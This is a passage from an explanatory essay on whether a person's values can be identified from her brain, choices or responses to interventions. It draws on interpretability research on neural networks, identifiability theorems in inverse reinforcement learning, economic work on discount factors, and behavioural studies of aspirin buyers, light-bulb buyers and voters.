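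In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter doubted that the inside of a brain is enough to determine what a person values. In a simple thermostat, a metal spring opens or closes a switch. We can't say what temperature the thermostat is "trying" to bring about until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. This is the labelling problem again, since the same mechanism could serve opposite goals.

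Ku replied that a system refers to the outside world only if saying so helps explain how it works. If "the cause of this sensation" explains a brain's behavior better than "this sensation" does, the brain is representing the cause. Her reply works better for people than for thermostats, because people's brains have some model of what their actions will bring about. The commenter then asked who the explanation is better for. A being that could predict every particle in the brain would not need to mention beliefs or wants, so someone would have to tell it to use human standards of interpretation.

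### Two agents with the same bids

Armstrong describes a simpler case, in which the messages between two parts of an agent distinguish a bias from a taste. The agent watches a film and then says what it would pay for a chocolate bar. In one film, someone wondering what to pay for the bar spins a wheel, which gives either £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone eats the chocolate, which either contains nuts or doesn't. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts.

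The agent consists of a modeller, which picks out the key features of the situation, and an assessor, which puts a price on things. Both receive the film and the question. The modeller then sends the assessor a message, gets a price back and outputs it. Armstrong compares two agents that make identical bids:

| Agent | Message after the wheel film | Message after the nuts film |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | The question alone | The question, and whether the bar has nuts |
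| Not human-like | The question, and which price came up | The question alone |

The assessor has the film as well as the message, so a detail can affect the price even when the modeller leaves it out. The wheel affects the price this way in the human-like agent. Armstrong points out that to call this a bias, we still need to assume that any key variable the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. Under that assumption, the agent's response to the wheel is a bias and its response to nuts is probably a preference. The second agent gets the opposite diagnosis, a preference concerning the wheel and an irrational response to nuts. Armstrong accepts this, though he would not call that agent human.

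His assumption is practical because it replaces a separate judgement about every influence on a bid with one general principle, which an experimenter who could intercept the message would know how to apply. But it seems to count some legitimate influences as mistakes and to miss some real mistakes. Music that a diner never notices may make her enjoy her meal more, and if she then pays more for it, she needn't be making a mistake. A roulette player may attend closely to how long it has been since the ball landed on red and price the next bet accordingly, even though it has no bearing on the odds. We could amend the principle to handle these cases, but only because we already have a view about which of them are mistakes.

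### Naming the parts

The modeller and the assessor were already labelled. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent, and only the third includes such labels. With black-box access, an observer can run the agent in any situation and so learn its policy. White-box access adds the algorithm, which the observer can follow step by step, like a programmer reading code with random strings for variable names. Structured white-box access adds what the parts do or mean, including which are beliefs and which are preferences. A perfect simulation of the buyer's brain would provide white-box access.

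Many algorithms produce the same policy, and the parts of each algorithm can be labelled in many ways. Consider a diagram in which "beliefs" and "preferences" both feed into an "action selector". Swapping the first two labels leaves the diagram's shape unchanged. We could also apply the first two labels only to wires and call everything else the action selector. The result is almost the planner that ignores its reward function, and it is simpler than the sensible labelling because it doesn't require specifying where the three parts begin and end. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour but a poor one for labelling the algorithm's parts.

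Armstrong would instead add assumptions about what the names mean. For example, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in them tend to come with personal crises, and a red face and shouting are signs of anger. With enough such assumptions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference could fit the name. He does not know whether a few would be enough. He also considers the pessimistic possibility that values, beliefs and biases are so tangled that even extensive examples would not separate them.

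One commenter asked what happens if no part of the algorithm corresponds to preferences because onlookers calculate them from many parts at once. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, though he thought they might still prove to be a natural one. Another commenter was more optimistic that simplicity could help identify preferences, since dividing a program into modules often shortens it. For example, hockey teams change ends for the second period, and a description that separates a team's aims from the rest of its play can account for this by changing only the aims. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a description most is unlikely to be the one that isolates preferences, and that people find it easy to isolate preferences because they share a way of understanding minds. He also said the question deserved empirical study.

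The hockey example is more persuasive than that answer implies. Changing ends is an intervention that reverses what each team is trying to do without changing its skills, so it gives an observer some reason to draw the boundary between goals and skills. But the observer has to know, or assume, that the skills stayed the same.

### Does full access pick out one explanation?

Researchers can already record and overwrite every number inside an artificial neural network. If full access were enough to single out one explanation, it should do so in these networks.

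Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

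The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the inner layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which is mildly encouraging because brains perform many tasks, but the decline levelled off after four tasks.

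Some of these tests are weak, which is part of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two components, A and B. Each copies the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. But setting A to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the input, which refutes the explanation with only B. Setting B to 1 refutes the one with only A, which leaves the explanation that includes both. However, the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed an intervention test, so such tests don't always narrow the explanations to one.

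How much causal structure rules out depends on how freely we may translate neurons into variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without any limit on the translation, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that each layer of the network preserves all the information in the input and can still lead to any output. Geiger and colleagues regard this result as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's objection, because it applies even when we require the right responses to interventions.

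Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. They trained flexible translations between the models and a simple algorithm for the task. The algorithm then predicted the effects of interventions with 100% accuracy, even in untrained models with random weights. Accuracy was low for names that had not appeared in training. A translation that powerful can do much of the task itself, so we can learn little about the model from its success.

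Every decomposition of the buyer is an algorithm that produces her choices. If her brain met the theorem's assumptions, an observer using an unrestricted translation could find any of these algorithms in it, including the list of choices and the account in which she wants the opposite of everything. Brains probably don't meet the assumptions exactly, since they seem to discard much of what reaches the senses. Still, the theorem shows that an observer has to restrict the translation somehow before a match with the brain's causal processes can rule out any decomposition.

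Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They are inclined to accept that even a contrived translation shows that a system implements an algorithm, because it lets someone control the system. But they want a good explanation to predict new cases too. If a child really compares pairs of faces and shapes using the algorithm from their example, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows. Translations that follow the system's way of encoding information are more likely to pass this kind of test. Many researchers therefore allow only linear translations, which can rotate and stretch the space of neuron values but not bend it.

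*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear translations can mislead too. Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is plural, and we add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but affects nothing. A linear translation can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model without adding a neuron.

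They also found a less obvious case in a model that adds two-digit numbers. Using a linear translation, they located a variable that seemed to carry the one. Overwriting it could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the part of the model's activity that contained the variable, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is good evidence that the model adds in some other way, but it isn't conclusive, because other components can sometimes compensate for a deleted one. Similarly, if overwriting a variable changed the buyer's bid, that would not prove that she normally uses the variable to decide.

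Some rival explanations of a brain would not matter to someone who wants to know what a person values. For example, two explanations might place the same preference in different neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks consistently learned the same algorithm for a task but represented it differently depending on their random starting points, though these networks have nothing much like values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined language models from three families and found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If brains are similar, the mechanism would be hardest to identify when a person is torn between options.

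Sign reversal is different, because the rival readings give opposite accounts of what the person wants. Restricting the translation to linear maps does not remove it, since multiplying by −1 is linear. When Méloux and colleagues counted readings of their circuits, they deliberately ignored those that differed only in swapping 0 and 1. The choice of labels is a convention for a logic gate, but swapping them in the buyer's preference turns wanting the chocolates into wanting to avoid them. Something else has to fix the labels, such as Ku's charity or the idea that a preference normally tends to bring about what is preferred.

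### Present brain models

Nobody can yet run such tests on a person. Geiger and colleagues say we are far from being able to record and intervene in brains without limit. Neuroscientists have mapped the connections in the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion. Even a complete map of a human brain's connections, called a connectome, would not fully specify how each neuron responds to the others. An emulation, meaning a simulation that reproduces the brain's workings, would need that information.

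Other models predict behaviour directly, without modelling the brain. Centaur, which appeared in 2025, is a language model that researchers trained further on the choices of about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It can predict choices in some experiments outside its training data. But overwriting one of its internal variables shows how Centaur arrives at its predictions, which may not be how people arrive at their choices. Experimenters can stimulate regions of a living brain, but far less precisely than Ku's proposal would require. They mostly intervene from outside, by changing a person's surroundings or the condition in which she chooses.

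## Changing the environment when the form of rationality is known

Computer scientists have proved several theorems showing that changing a person's surroundings can reveal much about what she values, if we already know her planner, the process that turns her values into choices. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows any reward function to fit her behavior, because that theorem places no restriction on the planner. In the results discussed here, the observer fixes the planner's form in advance, for example by assuming that the person always takes the best available action.

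In this literature, an environment consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, and the transition dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action takes her from one state to another. It usually also includes her discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she cares about later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later and 81% as much if it comes two steps later. In the terms used so far, the discount factor is part of the planner.

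### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward function. The first, which they call representational, covers harmless changes of units, such as turning rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states into 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They also set aside the reward function that gives every state the same reward, because someone who cares about nothing might do anything, including act exactly like someone who cares a lot.

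The other kind of ambiguity, experimental ambiguity, remains only because nobody has yet tried the right environment. Suppose an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead of x when y is four steps away and x is eleven, then y must be rewarding.

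Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can choose any transition dynamics. The agent is perfectly rational, and its rewards depend only on which state it is in. The experimenter works in two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One experiment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar procedure finds the worst.
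2. Measure the rest. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, raise α next time, and if it stays, lower α. Each experiment halves the uncertainty about every state at once.

Rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. With d states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of experiments needed grows only as log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 experiments are enough.

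Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the experimenter saw the agent's whole policy in a single maze, even the best of many estimates was off by more than 5 for at least one square. Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

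The second stage works only if the agent weighs gambles as the experimenter assumes. Suppose a person treats a one-in-three chance of the worst outcome as if it were one in two. In a state exactly halfway between worst and best, she will be indifferent when α is ⅓, and the experimenter will record a reward of 0.67 instead of 0.5. More rounds would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

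### A second environment for noisy choices

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore study noisily rational agents whose choice probabilities follow an exact formula. If an observer knows such a person's policy in one environment, the compatible reward functions are exactly those of the form

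R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The terms are:

- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- π(a|s) is how often she takes that action in that state, and λ measures how noisy her choices are. Other things being equal, an action she takes often must be rewarding.
- v(s) is the value of being in state s, meaning everything she can expect from then on.
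- T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action takes her to s′, and γ is her discount factor. The sum is therefore the average value of where she ends up. If an action leads somewhere good, that may be why she takes it, so the action itself need not be rewarding.

Her behaviour does not determine v, the values of the states, however long we watch her. For any values we assign, exactly one reward function gives the states those values and produces the observed choices. With n states, this leaves n numbers free.

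Here is a small case. Someone with a sledge spends each turn at the bottom or the top of a hill. At the bottom she can rest or climb, and at the top she can rest or sledge down. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose she takes each option half the time. Her choices fit all three of these reward functions:

| Reward function | Rest at bottom | Climb | Rest at top | Sledge down | Chance of climbing if this is her last turn |
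|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Likes the top | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Dislikes the top | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 73% |

In the middle row, the top is worth 2 more to her than the bottom. Climbing lowers her reward by 1 now, but it gets her to the top next turn, which is worth an extra 1 after discounting. These effects cancel, so she climbs half the time. The last row is the opposite of the middle one and fits equally well. In general, if the top is worth d more than the bottom, the four rewards are 0, −d/2, d/2 and d, and d can be any number. We can also add the same constant to all four.

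Now suppose she has the same reward function but knows that this is her last turn. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate rewards matter. The last column shows that the three reward functions now predict different choices. Each possible value of d gives a different percentage, so if she climbs 27% of the time, d must be 2, and only the constant remains unknown.

Changing the transition dynamics can have the same effect. If someone moved her to the top or bottom at random after every turn, regardless of what she did, her choices would again reflect only the immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies observed under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition dynamics, either determine the reward function up to a constant or show that no single reward function fits both policies.

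*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy-to-check test of whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward function. Each state and action gives one equation, which states that both environments imply the same reward. With n states, there are 2n unknowns, one for the value of each state in each environment. The reward function is identified up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The hill has two states, so there are four unknowns, and three of its four equations are independent, which is enough. In a simulated grid with 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the rewards up to a constant by changing only the discount factor and, separately, by changing only how often moves went astray.

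Passing this test doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Suppose the sledger is indifferent, and we observe her with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, which pass the test. If in the second environment she happens to climb, and to rest at the top, 51% of the time instead of 50%, we will conclude that d is 4, a taste for the top twice as strong as in the middle row. With a discount factor of zero, an error of one percentage point would change d by only 0.08.

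Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments we try. Suppose the state also includes the weather, which the sledger can't affect. If she enjoys sunshine, her reward is higher on sunny days whatever she chooses, so her enjoyment never affects her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such variable prevents us from identifying the reward, even up to a constant. An experimenter would have to give her some control over the weather to learn whether she likes sunshine. This seems a serious limitation for learning about people, who care about many things they can't influence.

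Failing to recover the rewards matters less for prediction. In a grid where wind pushes the agent around, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the rewards. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, they could work out the best behaviour under new patterns.

### The unknown discount factor in economics

So far, the observer has known the discount factor. Suppose she doesn't, and she sees the agent on the grid choose y, four steps away, over x, eleven steps away. If the agent's discount factor is 0.95, y must be at least 70% as rewarding as x, but if it is 0.8, y need only be 21% as rewarding.

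Economists face this problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer preferences from repeated decisions that affect a person's later options. Rust showed in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that choices alone do not identify the discount factor, because for any discount factor, some set of payoffs explains the choices perfectly. Most researchers therefore assume a value, often 0.95.

A popular alternative is to find something that changes a person's prospects but not her current payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives the example of a US drug insurance plan. Patients paid 25% of their additional costs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead cuts back as she approaches the $2,510 threshold, while one who ignores the future cuts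 back only after reaching it. This argument needs an exclusion restriction, which here is the assumption that a given drug is worth the same to her now whether she has spent $1,000 or $2,400 so far.

Abbring and Daljord show that the intuitive restriction on current payoffs generally leaves several discount factors possible, though only finitely many once we exclude values very close to 1. A person may respond to a change in her prospects because she cares a little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same data equally well. Many economists have cited Magnac and Thesmar as proving that this restriction reveals the discount factor, but Magnac and Thesmar proved uniqueness under a different assumption, about the difference in value between two particular sequences of choices. That difference includes future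 payoffs as well as current ones, so it is hard to say when the assumption holds.

The restriction does identify a single value in some problems, such as deciding when to permanently stop doing something. It also makes the model testable by ruling out some patterns of choices. Without the restriction, the model can fit any pattern.

Restrictions on the payoffs themselves can help too. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, study which crops farmers planted in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. One group planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Assuming that this group's payoff moves in one direction as market profitability rises puts its discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, so these farmers appear more impatient than economists usually suppose. We can't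 tell from the estimate whether their impatience reflects what they value or is a mistake.

Even these results assume that the economist knows the distribution of the random part of people's choices. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang, who show that if we assume almost nothing about that distribution, every discount factor from 0 to 1 becomes possible again.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

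An observer who assumes the wrong planner can get a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the sledger likes the top, as in the middle row of the table, and has a discount factor of 0.9. She climbs 69% of the time because she looks forward to being at the top, and once there she rests 69% of the time. An observer who thinks she ignores the future will conclude that she enjoys climbing and would rather rest at the top than sledge down. Both conclusions are backwards. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that people ignore the future.

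Other mistakes don't affect the observer's ranking of the person's options. For example, if she thinks λ is 1 when it is really 2, she will infer rewards that are half their true size but in the right order.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a general condition that separates the two cases. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same way. Inference with a mistaken planner is sure to recover a reward function equivalent to the person's only if, for every reward function, the person behaves exactly as that planner would with an equivalent one. The mistake about λ meets this condition because halving every reward preserves the ranking, but the mistake about the future doesn't meet it.

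That condition shows which mistakes are harmful, but not how harmful they are. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one, and conclude that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the rewards. This is worrying because they also think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. Researchers can already detect differences between human choices and choices simulated from the standard planners.

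We could try to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. Skalse and Abate mention a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues. Observing a person in many tasks should help if she plans the same way in all of them. For example, if she behaves differently in the same maze when her goal changes, her planner can't be one that ignores her goals. But observing more tasks can't rule out sign reversal, just as observing more conditions can't. Telling the observer what the person wants in a few tasks would determine the sign, as would assuming that she is roughly rational.

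The theorems also assume that the reward function stays the same when the environment changes. A programmer can ensure this for a simulated agent, but a person may enjoy a climb less when she knows that someone will move her at random afterwards. Comparing her choices in the two environments will then mislead us. If her rewards can differ freely between environments, observing her in one gives us no information about her rewards in another. Many of the results describe two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, and it is hard to see how we could find two such people without already knowing what they value. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent as its environment changes, which avoids that problem but still requires the agent's rewards to stay fixed.

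Observing the person's choices in more environments can expose a false assumption, because sometimes no reward function fits them all. It doesn't show whether the assumption about how she plans was wrong or her rewards changed. The theorems therefore establish that interventions can identify a person's reward function, up to a constant, for an observer who already knows how she plans and that her values stay fixed.

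In principle, this extends to interventions on a person's condition. A new discount factor changes how she plans but not her options, and an observer can still use it to identify her rewards because he knows exactly how it affects her choices. If we knew as precisely how anger or hurry affected someone's planning, and knew that they didn't change her values, her angry and hurried choices would be as informative as her calm ones.

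## Changing what the person knows

Giving someone information comes closer to that standard than making her angry or hurrying her. Economists have a well-developed account of how a belief about a risk should affect a decision, and learning the true size of a risk doesn't usually seem to change what a person wants. If the information changes only her beliefs, any change it causes in her choice must come from the change in her beliefs.

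Suppose a doctor offers a patient a drug that is certain to relieve her pain but causes a serious side effect in 1% of people, and she refuses it. She may think the risk is 20%, or she may know it is 1% and dread the side effect far more than most people do. Let relief have a reward of 10, and let her take the drug only if its expected reward is above zero. The expected reward is 10 minus the product of the risk she perceives and the badness of the side effect.

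| Account of the patient | Risk she believes in at first | Badness of the side effect | Expected reward at first | Expected reward once she believes the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 20% | 100 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Fearful | 1% | 2,000 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

Both accounts predict that the patient will refuse the drug at first. After the doctor tells her the true risk, she will accept the drug if she was misinformed, but still refuse if she is fearful.

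The doctor can also learn how much the patient minds the side effect. Suppose the side effect is k times as bad for her as the relief is good. She takes the drug if she believes the risk is below 1/k. If she refuses at 20% and accepts at 1%, k must be between 5 and 100. If the doctor could set her belief to any figure and found that she switched at 4%, k would be 25.

This reasoning assumes that the information changes her belief about the risk and nothing else that affects her choice (an exclusion restriction). The doctor also has to know what she believes afterwards. If she only half trusts him and her estimate falls to 5%, she will refuse whenever k is above 20, but he will conclude that k is above 100. Finally, he has to assume that she is trying to get what she wants, to rule out sign reversal.

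### Beliefs revealed by bets

An observer could instead measure a person's beliefs without changing them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose doing this with bets. The observer assumes just enough about the person's preferences to infer from her bets what she thinks is likely. Often the assumption is little more than that she wants more money. The observer then compares her beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the observer looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to infer her preferences from her other choices.

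Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times. A gambler can bet on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of winning $1 if the coin lands heads, or on tails, which gives her a 45% chance of winning $1 if it lands tails. If she bets on tails, she must think tails has a probability of at least 55%. She seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

A more elaborate bet measures her belief exactly. She names a number q between 0 and 1, then a computer draws a random number r. If r is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the next flip is tails. Otherwise, she wins $1 with probability r if it is heads. If she thinks tails has probability b, her chance of winning is b(1 − r) in the first case and (1 − b)r in the second. The first chance is higher exactly when r is below b, so she does best by naming q = b.

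Knowing about a person's mistake can help an observer work out what she likes. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, someone has just seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a gamble that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She gets one less piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands, and she would have taken the first gamble if she had seen no earlier flips. If she thinks tails is due, her choice makes sense because it gives her oranges in the outcome she considers likelier. She must therefore like oranges more than apples.

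These inferences assume that a dollar, or an orange, is worth the same to her however the coin lands. This is plausible for a coin but fails when she already has a stake in the outcome. An investor whose savings are in shares will need money more if the market falls, so she may bet on a fall without expecting one. Likewise, money may be worth more or less to the patient if she becomes ill. The doctor could avoid this by offering her a bet on whether a stranger who takes the drug will have the side effect, but she may think her own risk is different.

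The gambler's bets also can't rule out that she has no false beliefs and simply enjoys betting against streaks. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a preference "wacky" and reply that economists always rely on assumptions that choices can't test, even when they assume perfect rationality. For example, a woman who picks cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice might still be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without a choice, and nothing she chose could rule this out. This is a good reply to economists who think that choices alone reveal welfare. But it also supports Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that observers need assumptions from elsewhere, and Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their own assumptions may contain value judgements.

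Kőszegi and Rabin's method can also show that someone is mistaken without showing what she wants. Suppose a pregnant woman would now choose to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but then asks for one during labour. She was wrong about what she would do. Her later choice is the better guide to her values if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is better if the pain overcame a resolution she still endorses. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other cases where the two explanations make different predictions.

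### Shoppers, light bulbs and voters

At one American pharmacy chain, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29, while the chain's own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, cost $1.99. Some people who buy Bayer may value the brand, and others may not know that the tablets are equivalent. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) examines what experts buy for themselves, using records of more than 77 million shopping trips by about 125,000 households between 2004 and 2011 and surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge.

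Pharmacists chose national brands for 9% of their headache remedies, compared with 26% for the average shopper. Among people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain in the same area and period, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than others to buy the store brand. Shoppers who could name the active ingredients of all five leading brands were 19 points more likely to buy it than those who could name none.

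This study uses the choices of informed strangers to estimate what a shopper would choose if informed. The comparison would mislead us if pharmacists cared less about brands or more about saving money for reasons unrelated to what they know. Bronnenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern among health workers who no longer had a job, so staff discounts can't explain it. Health workers were also no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, which suggests that they are not just thriftier. It is harder to explain why chefs were 11 points more likely than other people to buy store-brand headache remedies, since people don't learn about aspirin from cooking. Chefs may have learned a general lesson about brands, or they may just care less about them.

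Even if the average is right, it may not apply to a particular shopper. In a radio report that WJCT (2013) published, one man said he had bought a brand-name painkiller because he didn't want his wife to think he was cheap. A woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. A lawyer had decided that finding out about the alternatives wasn't worth his time. A lesson on active ingredients might change what the lawyer buys, but it would give the woman little reason to switch.

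Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, came closer to rerunning a decision, because they tested most of their participants before and after informing them. They gave 1,533 Americans $10 each to spend on light bulbs. Participants could buy one compact fluorescent bulb, which uses little electricity and lasts for years, or four traditional incandescent bulbs. They chose at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and chose at the same prices again. The experimenters picked one choice at random and carried it out.

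People in the treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. The cost information raised the amount people were willing to pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30, relative to the control group. When both packs cost the same, 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The other 23% still preferred the incandescent bulbs.

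The stand-in here is the same person a few minutes later, about as close a match as an experimenter can get. To treat the change in her choices as the size of her earlier mistake, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information was a "pure nudge", that is, it corrected her beliefs, drew her full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. They consider this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, some participants might have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the experimenters. To test for this, Allcott and Taubinsky made the purpose of the study harder to guess by telling some of the informed group that fluorescent bulbs also contain mercury and take longer to warm up. The effect was about the same.

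The information may not have fully corrected people's beliefs. Afterwards, only about 30% of the informed group gave roughly the right figure for the electricity savings. The median estimate rose, but the estimates varied so much that Allcott and Taubinsky could not detect a change in the average. In a second experiment, at a large home improvement shop, information about energy costs had no statistically significant effect on what customers bought, perhaps because they had other information available or because the busy shop made it harder to take in what they were told.

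Assumptions about which mistakes remain after people are informed can reverse the conclusion. If the information removed every mistake, banning incandescent bulbs would make buyers worse off by an average of $0.44 per pack, because some of them strongly prefer those bulbs. But many informed people still valued the two packs almost equally, which is odd if they fully appreciated a $40 saving. Perhaps they neglected it because it would arrive in small amounts over many years. In a rough calculation that uses the same choices but treats this neglect as a mistake, Allcott and Taubinsky find that a ban would make buyers better off by $1.22 per pack.

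In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels simulated how people would have voted in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. Using surveys, he estimated how votes varied with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then predicted each person's fully informed vote. On average, a voter's actual probability of supporting a candidate differed from the prediction by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

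These results count against the idea that shortcuts can make up for what voters don't know. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels discusses President Ford's attempt to eat a tamale without removing its husk. Samuel Popkin, another political scientist, had called familiarity with a voter's culture an easy test of whether a candidate can relate to that voter's problems. Bartels answers that neither he nor Popkin knows whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude from this that Ford cared less about their concerns than Reagan did.

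Bartels's stand-in is a prediction based on better-informed people who resemble the voter in characteristics such as age and income. But people who look alike in a survey can want different things, and what they want may affect how much they learn. Someone who cares deeply about the environment may for that reason both read more about the candidates and vote differently. The simulated effect of knowledge would then include a difference that came from her values. Researchers who later extended the method to include turnout found that more knowledge would mainly lead more people to vote and strengthen the leanings they already had. It would change few votes, and those changes would largely average out.

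### When information changes more than beliefs

Pharmacists and well-informed voters may have had different values from other people even before they became informed. Comparing one person's choices before and after an experimenter informs her avoids this problem, but the information may do more than correct her beliefs.

The fearful patient, for example, already knows that the risk is 1%. The doctor gives her a leaflet with the correct figure and a moving story by someone whose pain has gone. The story raises the reward she attaches to relief from 10 to 25, so the drug's expected reward rises from −10 to 5 and she accepts it. The doctor will wrongly conclude that she had overestimated the risk.

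It is hard to say whether the story changed her values. She may have forgotten what life without pain is like, and the story corrected a false belief about what relief would bring. Or the writing may have moved her only briefly, and by next week relief will matter to her no more than before. A vivid description often both gives people facts and influences them in other ways.

Information can also change the outcomes of a choice. Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that people who believe in a brand-name painkiller may get more relief from it. If so, a shopper who learns that the tablets are identical may save $4 but get less relief from her headaches. Her old preference for Bayer would have rested on a false belief but still served her well, so her switch would not show that buying it had been a mistake.

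Telling a person facts also draws her attention to them. A buyer who spends two minutes reading about electricity costs will probably give them more weight than before. She may have given them too little at first, but she may now give them too much. An experimenter also has to choose which true facts to mention. In the light bulb experiment, adding the facts about mercury and warm-up times made little difference, but a photograph of the side effect might make a large difference in the doctor's surgery.

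Economists who study mistakes have to decide what to correct as well as how to correct it. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes an increasingly common approach in which researchers model both a person's welfare and the forces that lead her to choose unwisely. Those forces can include incorrect beliefs, as well as preferences that researchers judge normatively irrelevant and leave out of her welfare. The man who didn't want to look cheap might have such a preference, and researchers couldn't decide whether to leave it out from facts about aspirin alone.

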